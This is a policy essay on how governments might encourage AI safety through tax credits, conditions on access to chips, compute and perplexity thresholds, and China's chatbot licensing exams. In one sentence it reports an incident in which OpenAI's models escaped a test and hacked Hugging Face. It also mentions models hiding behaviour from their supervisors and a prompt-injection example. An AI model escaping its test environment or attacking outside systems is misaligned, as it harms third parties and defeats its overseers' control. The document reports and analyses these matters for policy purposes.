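Relabelling on this scale happened even though applicants had to go through a special audit. Firms could not easily invent research expenses, because the tax authority kept invoices from their business partners. But they could move a real expense to a different heading, which Chen and colleagues note may be hard for an auditor to spot. An AI lab's cloud-computing bill would also be real, and the invoice would show how many chips the lab rented but not what it used them for.

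The Chinese tax cut still produced a good deal of real research. Chen and colleagues find that a threshold can work better than a constant credit where relabelling is easy, because fewer firms claim and officials can check each one more carefully. That is a fair argument for a threshold in an economy with hundreds of thousands of manufacturers, but it is much weaker for frontier AI, where officials could examine every claimant closely under either design.

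But having so few claimants would also make relabelling harder to detect. Chen and colleagues detected it by comparing thousands of firms above and below a threshold, which they could not have done with five. For frontier developers, officials would have to examine each lab's accounts and judge its projects one by one. The relabelling would also be subtler, because an AI lab would pass off one kind of research as another, whereas the Chinese firms had passed off office costs as research.

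### Why safety research is hard to separate from other research

Arbel calls this the most serious objection to paying for safety research. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Suppose a lab trains an assistant to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The assistant becomes safer, because criminals can't hijack it as easily, and more useful, because a company can let it read web pages unsupervised. The lab would probably have done the work without a credit.

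*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when customers ask about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so it is willing to pay for a model that doesn't do it. Developers can reduce such errors through training in which people rate a model's answers, and they can use the same technique to make models less toxic or to stop them helping with misconduct. All of this work would easily count as "alignment" or "safety" in the advocacy group's list.

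A single training run can serve as both ordinary AI research and safety research. If a lab spends $100 million teaching a model to follow complicated instructions, partly so that it will obey safety rules, an accountant could call 10% of the cost safety research, or 60%, without lying. A law against false claims would therefore catch a lab that claimed the credit for an imaginary project, but would do very little to stop one from always claiming the highest share it could defend.

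Officials can't resolve the question with test results either. Because safety scores tend to rise with general capability, a lab could spend the $100 million on ordinary training and then show officials a higher score. Eyal and Arbel use the term "safety-washing" for initiatives that give an appearance of safety without much substance, though in this case the lab might not know it was doing so.

Eyal and Arbel model their credit on the one the United States introduced in 1983 for rare-disease drugs. Eligibility for that credit is easier to verify. Officials can establish how many people have a disease without relying on the company, and a drug has to pass clinical trials before anyone can sell it. A company can't make a drug for high blood pressure qualify by changing a budget heading. Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel recognise the difference, but argue that waiting for perfect measures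 would favour capability research. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, and refine them later.

It would probably be better to start with narrowly defined fields of research. A credit could cover only work that customers hardly pay for, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or would hide its behaviour from the people supervising it. This would leave out a lot of useful research on robustness, but labs already have a commercial reason to do that. Adding a field later would also be easier than removing one after companies had collected money for it for years.

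### Would cheating be irrational?

As Arbel argues, elaborate schemes to divert a safety subsidy into capability research would probably be irrational, because a lab that wants another $75 million for training can raise it from investors.

But a lab can relabel research without diverting any of it. The lab carries on with the work it had already planned, and its tax department claims a credit for it. The people who decide how to train models need only fill in a form about what each project was for. Chinese manufacturers also had plenty of commercial reasons to run their businesses well, yet many appear to have relabelled their office costs when it reduced their taxes.

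Whether relabelling pays depends on what happens to a lab that gets caught. Suppose the credit covers only the increase, so the lab gains $25 million, and the paperwork costs $1 million. If a lab that is caught must repay the $25 million and pay a fine of the same size, relabelling is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 48%. If the resulting scandal would also cost the lab $1 billion in lost business, the chance would have to be below about 2.3% for relabelling to be profitable.

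Arbel mentions "potential reputational blowback", and the second figure shows how much that could matter. A lab that had fabricated its safety research would face blowback, but this is much less likely for a lab that had called 60% of a training run safety research when the IRS thought 20% was right. Companies often disagree with the tax authority about such things, usually in private, and few customers would leave over it. Arbel is therefore probably right about outright fraud and wrong about aggressive accounting, which is the more likely problem.

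Frontier developers pay attention to tax credits. In 2025 OpenAI asked the American government to extend a 35% credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server makers and parts of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). It has also asked the Treasury to update a rule on rented computers in the general research credit. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, an opinion column, supports the request and explains that the Treasury uses the rule to stop companies from claiming a credit for renting their own computers back to themselves. The two requests show that a lab with access to enormous sums from investors still thinks tax credits are worth pursuing, though both were legitimate lobbying and don't show that OpenAI would cheat.

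### Is any credit large enough to matter?

OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the company. A $75 million credit is about one seven-thousandth of that total. The commitments run over several years and the credit would come every year, but even ten credits would be a very small part of the company's planned spending.

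This comparison is a little unfair, because the credit only has to change how a lab divides its budget. A 25% credit cuts the price of a dollar of safety research to 75 cents. Suppose the lab in the earlier example is honest, gets the credit on all its qualifying spending and keeps putting in $200 million of its own money. It can then do about $267 million of safety research, a third more than before, with the state paying for the extra $67 million.

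A third more safety research would be useful, but it would not close the gap that worries the credits' proponents. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that labs invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making AI powerful than in making it safe. If a lab spends 100 times as much on capability as on safety, a third more safety research lowers the ratio to 75. OpenAI's safety team would have needed ten to twenty times the computing power it got to reach the share it had been promised, and a 25% discount rarely leads to an increase that large.

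That team may have been short of computing power rather than money. In a post that Haykel quotes, Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". When a lab has too few chips for all its projects, a chip that goes to the safety team can't train the next product. The lab then gives up revenue from that product, or its lead over a competitor, and this loss could be far larger than the price of the computing. A credit based on what the lab pays for its chips would cover a small part of the loss.

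A credit would also be worth nothing to a lab that makes a loss, because it has no tax bill to reduce. Haykel suggests Congress could pay such labs in cash or let them sell their credits to profitable companies. Both methods would work, but they would make false claims more attractive, because a start-up with no profits and few assets could collect the money and have nothing left when the IRS asked for it back.

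The credit for buyers could be much larger. Arbel gives the example of a 10% tax credit on every token that a business buys from a certified AI service. If a lab had $20 billion a year in eligible sales, its customers would receive $2 billion in credits, and the lab could capture some of that by raising prices or winning business from uncertified rivals. A frontier developer would very likely change its plans for that much money. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have the same incentive, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits.

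Relabelling research would not help a lab benefit from the buyers' credit, which depends on a certificate for the finished system. But the certificate would have to cover qualities such as resistance to deceptive behaviour, and Arbel concedes that there may not yet be comprehensive criteria for these. A lab with $2 billion at stake would work hard to pass whatever test the certifier chose. Buyers could also inflate their usage, a risk the Huxiu commentary raised about Chinese computing vouchers. The research credit is too small to change much, while the buyers' credit is large enough but depends on a test that doesn't exist yet.

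### What if the subsidy works as intended?

Even an honestly claimed subsidy may not make AI safer, because competitors and customers react to it. Economists have studied these reactions with mathematical models. The models can show which assumptions matter, but they can't predict how large the effects would be.

Tsoy models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training, and accidents become rarer as they use more safety data. A subsidy makes this data cheaper, so they buy more. If doubling the data halves the accidents, a 25% subsidy to the firms leads to about 15% more safety data and 13% fewer accidents.

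In Tsoy's model, a subsidy to the provider can fail to increase total safety, because firms that already do their own safety training respond to a safer AI model by doing less. The subsidy helps only if the provider does so much that the firms have stopped adding to it. This is a problem for the research credits, which would go mainly to AI developers. Tsoy's reasoning applies to ordinary errors, such as the travel agency's bad legal advice. It leaves out catastrophic risks, which the firms using an AI model have little ability or incentive to reduce themselves, so a subsidy to the provider might work better there. Tsoy also assumes that the state enforces its rules perfectly, and so doesn't consider gaming.

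*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) does include disasters, and its results are less encouraging. In its model, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, but a disaster leaves everyone worse off. Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when a government makes computing cheaper.

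Let x be the computing that a developer uses for safety and y the computing it uses for performance. Leaving out constants, its performance is y^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are x^α divided by performance^θ. Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. If a developer multiplies both x and y by k, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of k^(α − βθ).

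Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If it uses four times as much computing for both purposes, the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 86%. If θ is only 0.5, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1, and the chance rises to 93%. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their computing. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing for everyone still reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β and increases it when θ is smaller.

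Unless θ is fairly low, a moderate subsidy to a single developer reduces safety, because the race remains close and more computing goes into performance. A very large subsidy increases safety, because competitors have practically no chance of winning and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. As its computing becomes almost free, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. This assumes that a better system wins the race but doesn't increase the prize. If a more powerful system earned more, the developer would have a reason to keep improving performance even without rivals.

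Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer reliably improves safety only when that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the developers differ only somewhat in this belief, the subsidy can be harmful, because the less careful one may cut corners to keep up. The researchers solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, so there may be exceptions that they did not test.

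*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, gives a broadly similar result. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

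Unlike the subsidy that Jensen and colleagues studied, a safety credit is meant to make computing cheaper for safety research but not for capability research. If a lab can claim 25% of each extra dollar it spends on capability by calling it robustness research, the credit makes both cheaper, as that subsidy does. When powerful systems are hard enough to make safe, their model implies that such a credit would increase the danger as well as waste public money. The added danger would be tiny for a credit of $75 million, but it would grow with the credit, so a government could not make up for relabelling by paying more.

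Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing. A government that supplied the chips itself could at least see how much computing each lab used, which budget headings do not show.

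## Can access to computing power be made conditional on safety?

OpenAI's safety team ran short of computing power. A tax credit does little for a team in that position when its company has too few chips for all its projects. A state that controlled access to chips could offer more of them to firms that accept safety rules and fewer to firms that don't. Frontier developers could hardly refuse, because they need chips to train and run their models.

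Computing power works better as a reward for safety than as a measure for deciding which models a rule covers.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued for governing AI through control of chips. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models easily, but chips are physical objects. A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver them, and quantifiable, because officials can count them and work out how much computing they can do.

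They also come from very few suppliers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer computing power towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. They also warn that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, that some specialised models are dangerous without much computing, and that controls give buyers a reason to evade them. Counting chips shows how much a developer can do but not how carefully it works, so somebody would still have to check whether it meets the safety condition.

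### Who would grant access, and what a breach would cost

Belfield proposes that governments let a company build up a very large stock of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. The company would have to tell the government about each frontier training run in advance. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get approval. It would also report how it protects its models from theft and share the results of safety tests.

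Auditors would use anonymised reports from data centres to check for secret training runs. In one method Belfield describes, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If a lab secretly used 1,000 of its 25,000 chips, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. But the auditor can only sample chips it knows about, so Belfield also wants a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity.

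A company that broke the rules could lose access to more chips, and regulators could halt the training run involved. A cloud provider can immediately cut off a company that rents its computing power, but a company that owns its chips would keep them and only be unable to add more. A lab that planned to double its computing power within a year would then end the year with half of what it had planned. For a frontier developer, that is a much larger loss than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

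Cutting off a company's computing power may be hard to use as a penalty because it is so severe. A government that sees AI as a race with a rival country will not want to cripple its own leading company over a late report. It would also need smaller penalties, such as delaying one delivery, or firms would reasonably conclude that it was bluffing.

Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger methods, including letting a regulator restrict chips remotely and requiring several parties to consent to a training run. These methods would work even on chips a company already owned, but whoever held the controls would have great power over the industry. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using such controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.

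Belfield would extend the bargain to countries. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The United States briefly adopted something similar. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that limited chip exports to most of the world but let approved data-centre operators import more if they met security standards. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, a new administration announced that it would rescind it. The standards dealt mainly with theft and diversion of chips, not with whether the models trained on them were safe.

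### The chips Nvidia designed for China

American export controls show how a chip company responds to a threshold. They are meant to slow China's military and technological progress, not to make AI safer, but each limit is a notch like those in the car subsidies. A company can sell a chip just below the limit to a huge market, but to sell one just above it, the company needs a licence that the government may refuse.

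In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that reached both of two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because large training runs spread their work over thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100 was above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it offered China the H800, a version of its newer H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

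The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The rule had covered two features of a chip, and in the H800 Nvidia had reduced only the one its customers needed less.

In October 2023 the department stopped using data-exchange speed as a criterion. It restricted every data-centre chip with a processing score of at least 4,800, and most with at least 2,400. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, it also restricted chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 3.2. Nvidia prepared three new chips, each just below a different limit.

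| Chip for China | Relevant limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Data exchange, 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H800 (2023) | Data exchange, 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 (2024) | Processing score, 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 (2024) | Performance density, 3.2 | about 3.1 |
| L2 (2024) | Processing score, 1,600 | 1,544 |

The H20 scored 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. The H100 scores about 15,800, so Nvidia had given up 85% of its processing power to get under the limit. Even a well-placed limit produces bunching while giving the state what it wanted, so the H20's closeness to the limit does not show that the rule had failed. The weakness was again that the rule did not cover an important feature, in this case memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100.

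In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff, she would restrict exports of the new chip the very next day. The government took until April 2025, 16 months later, to tell Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or data-exchange speed. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion.

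The policy changed direction in the summer of 2025, when the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 let officials consider licences for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits, with a score of about 20,900 and a memory speed of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. AMD had launched that chip in 2024, so in this case officials seem to have fitted the limits to the product.

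A safety condition on chips would face the same two problems. The regulated company can redesign a product faster than officials can rewrite a rule, and a government that controls something valuable may sell access to it instead of insisting on the condition.

### Why 10^26 operations no longer identifies the strongest models

A training-compute threshold applies the same arithmetic to models instead of chips. Belfield defends it as a proxy that officials can apply before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. It also spares small firms, because few companies can afford such large training runs. By 2024, 10^26 operations had become the usual threshold, and California and New York wrote it into law.

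In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, these included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

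Anthropic's methods had improved, so it needed fewer operations, and there is no sign that it was trying to stay under the threshold. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A Claude model trained with just under 10^26 operations would have used less than five times as many, and it is far more capable. SB 53 requires a release report only for models above the threshold, so most of the year's Claude models would not have needed one.

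Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left a serious incident outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

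Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the level of leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). In an earlier post, carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that a bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

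Sacks has a point about cost, because many start-ups can raise enough money for a training run of 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. The run would therefore take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million. But Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure, unless it refers only to the very largest. Lowering the threshold for companies with large revenues, and leaving it where it is for others, would answer most of the objection.

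Even with a lower threshold, officials would still have to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several difficult cases. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and a law has to specify whether that computing counts towards the second model. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy. A model might one day keep learning after its release, so training never clearly ends. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept their models below the threshold.

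Suppose a lab uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model that it never releases. It then trains a smaller model on the large one's answers, which takes 5 × 10^25. If the law counts only the second run, the model that customers use is at half the threshold, although it gets much of its ability from a model at three times the threshold. The lab may have done this only because small models are cheaper to run.

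Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better on mathematics and coding when it had more time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, though its training compute was almost certainly under 10^26 operations.

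Belfield acknowledges that these proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. They have since done so, but this weakens the threshold more than it weakens the control of chips. McCandlish still regards computing as an important foundation of AI research, and a lab needs chips for experiments and serving customers as well as for its largest training run. But monitoring has to cover smaller clusters. At the same 40% efficiency, 25,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations, and 2,500 could perform 10^25 in the same time.

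### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

If the same number of operations now produces more capability, a regulator could try to measure what the training achieved. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use it to compare their models.

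A language model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which here is about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers also use the term "pretraining loss" for a model's log-perplexity after its first stage of training.

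Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight days after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits with safeguards before each step up. These would be promises between companies, but a state could enforce them by supplying chips only to developers that kept them.

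OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. A lab that could make its score look 0.02 worse than it was would therefore gain about seven weeks on a competitor that reported honestly.

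Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the publication of the scores but gave three objections to using them as a limit. One, made in his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

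Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses were nearly identical, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different text and that Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions, so comparisons between companies are rough. Comparisons among one company's models are more reliable and support the same conclusion.

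Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

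Perplexity therefore seems too easy to game when the reward is as valuable as chips. A carmaker chasing a range cutoff had to do well on a test, but a lab facing a perplexity limit would need to do badly, which is much easier to do on purpose.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

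Even honest scores are difficult to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 700 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they score 0.70 and 0.54. A fairly simple solution is to test every model on the same text and divide by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble the shared text without much trouble.

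Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress. Reasoning models that anyone can download still improved about half as fast as the best models did, even when their perplexity was the same. If the same held for the leading labs, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap gave labs a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

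Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and amend the standard. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit. Amendments would have to come much faster than they did with export controls, where the first rewrite took a year. At OpenAI's recent pace, log-perplexity falls by 0.156 in a year.

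Perplexity is more useful as a score that developers publish than as a condition for getting chips. Published scores revealed an acceleration that outsiders could not otherwise have measured. Developers had little reason to distort those scores, but they would have a strong one if their supply of chips depended on the results.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply a law to any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeded a certain amount, instead of measuring models to decide who is covered. The law's duties would cover everything the company did, including how it protected its research secrets and whether employees could sabotage its safety systems. SB 53 already does some of this by placing extra duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

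A developer-based rule would have covered o1-mini and this year's smaller Claude models. It would also remove most of the reason to keep a model under a threshold, since the company would be covered either way. Few companies would cut their research budgets by hundreds of millions of dollars to escape a reporting duty.

Companies might, however, account for the money differently. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a company that spent $1.2 billion could book $300 million of it as product engineering to stay below the threshold. Tax credits create the opposite incentive, because a lab gains by reporting more research. Officials could therefore compare what a company told the regulator with what it claimed as research on its tax return, though American tax returns are confidential and Congress would have to permit the comparison. A company could also divide its work between two affiliates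 that spent $600 million each, so the law would have to combine affiliates' spending.

A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, and cheaper methods are the reason compute thresholds are failing. It could include a large company that spent its AI budget on something harmless, such as sorting photographs. A sensible law would probably use the developer's size as its main test and keep a compute threshold for smaller companies.

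The total computing power a company controls might be a better test than its spending. Chips are harder to relabel than salaries, and a company that stayed below the limit to avoid oversight would give up computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. An evaluator with that access could have told OpenAI's safety team and the public how much of the promised 20% the team was getting.

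### Smuggled chips and rented ones

All of this depends on knowing who has the chips. A company that can't buy them openly may buy them through intermediaries in other countries who hide the real customer or destination. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, which by the earlier calculation could perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

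A server in a known place could help to locate a chip by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which only that chip could produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks of this kind on exported chips.

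A location check does not show who is using the chip. A company can rent computing from a data centre in another country without moving any hardware, and American export controls were written mainly for goods that cross a border. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. Two years later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented computing. The bill also needed the Senate's approval. The January 2026 rule on chips for China was narrower and required buyers to have procedures for checking their own remote customers.

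Customer checks would make a safety condition much easier to enforce, since a provider can cut off a customer without recovering any hardware. But the provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen, much as a Chinese city earned tax from the carmakers whose buses it registered. A customer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them saw a large job. Regulators would need to combine the providers' reports and check some independently.

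## Can a licence rest on tests that developers prepare for?

A state could also test each finished model and let the company release it only if it passes. China already does this with public chatbots. By July 2026 its internet regulator had approved 988 generative AI services, including 120 in May and June, according to *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026). The test mainly concerns political content, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is safe. But the system is useful evidence of how companies behave when they must pass a test to launch a product.

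### The rules of China's exam

The rules come from a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. Each company writes its own three sets of questions.

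| Type of question | Minimum written | Minimum tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Model must refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Model must answer | 500 | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

The last row blocks the easiest way to cheat, which is to refuse every question. A chatbot that did this would get full marks on the forbidden questions but fail on the acceptable ones, which cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. The two refusal limits appear in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% mark is a requirement in the main text.

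Because the pass marks are averages, a model can fail completely on one subject and still pass. A company's set of forbidden questions needs only 20 on each subject, such as the promotion of terrorism. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions on terrorism and correctly refuses the other 480 in the set. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the 20, and the model can get up to 15 wrong, so it would pass about 95% of the time. The first test would not catch the failure either, since only 50 of its 2,000 questions need to be about terrorism.

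A bigger weakness is that the company both writes the test questions and trains the model. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again, but it does not clearly require companies to keep the test questions out of training. A model could learn good answers to 2,000 questions and still answer a customer's new question badly.

Officials therefore run tests of their own. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024), a Financial Times report, describes a mandatory government review of models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Companies also prepared far more questions than the later standard's minimum. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), they had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would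 decline. About half of the latter dealt with political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Chatbots may score much lower when someone other than the developer writes the questions. Researchers at Fudan University tested several chatbots with their own questions about socialist values, and ByteDance's scored highest, with a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* (2024). The standard now requires 90% on the company's own questions. The comparison is rough, because Fudan chose hard questions and may have marked the answers strictly.

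### Coaches for chatbots

Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times passage in which an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou describes the official audit. A special team came to the office and worked in the conference room. The company failed the first time and did not clearly understand why. It asked its peers, made some guesses and passed the second time. The process took months.

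Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a "cottage industry" of agencies that train companies' chatbots to pass the tests, much as tutors prepare students for exams. Staff at such firms spoke to the Financial Times in 2024, so the business is older than the standard.

Official secrecy probably creates much of the demand for agencies, because a new company has no audit results to learn from, while an agency may have already taken twenty chatbots through the audit and seen how each one did.

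If a coaching agency explains which subjects worry officials, and the company changes how its model handles them, the state gets what it wanted, as it did when carmakers fitted larger batteries. Coaching becomes gaming when the agency collects the officials' actual questions and the company trains its model only on those. A regulator could encourage useful coaching by publishing its marking criteria and changing its questions often.

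### What happens after a model passes

Discussing the limit on refusals, a developer at a Shanghai internet company said that models have to respond during the official tests but nobody pays attention once they are live, Eulerpool reports. Some large chatbots avoided trouble by refusing every question about President Xi, and Moonshot's Kimi refused most of them.

These developers became more cautious after the exam, presumably because a bad answer about Xi would harm them more than a refusal. After an exam for dangerous capabilities, commercial pressure would usually favour less caution, because customers dislike refusals. A developer could win business by making its model refuse less often once it had passed.

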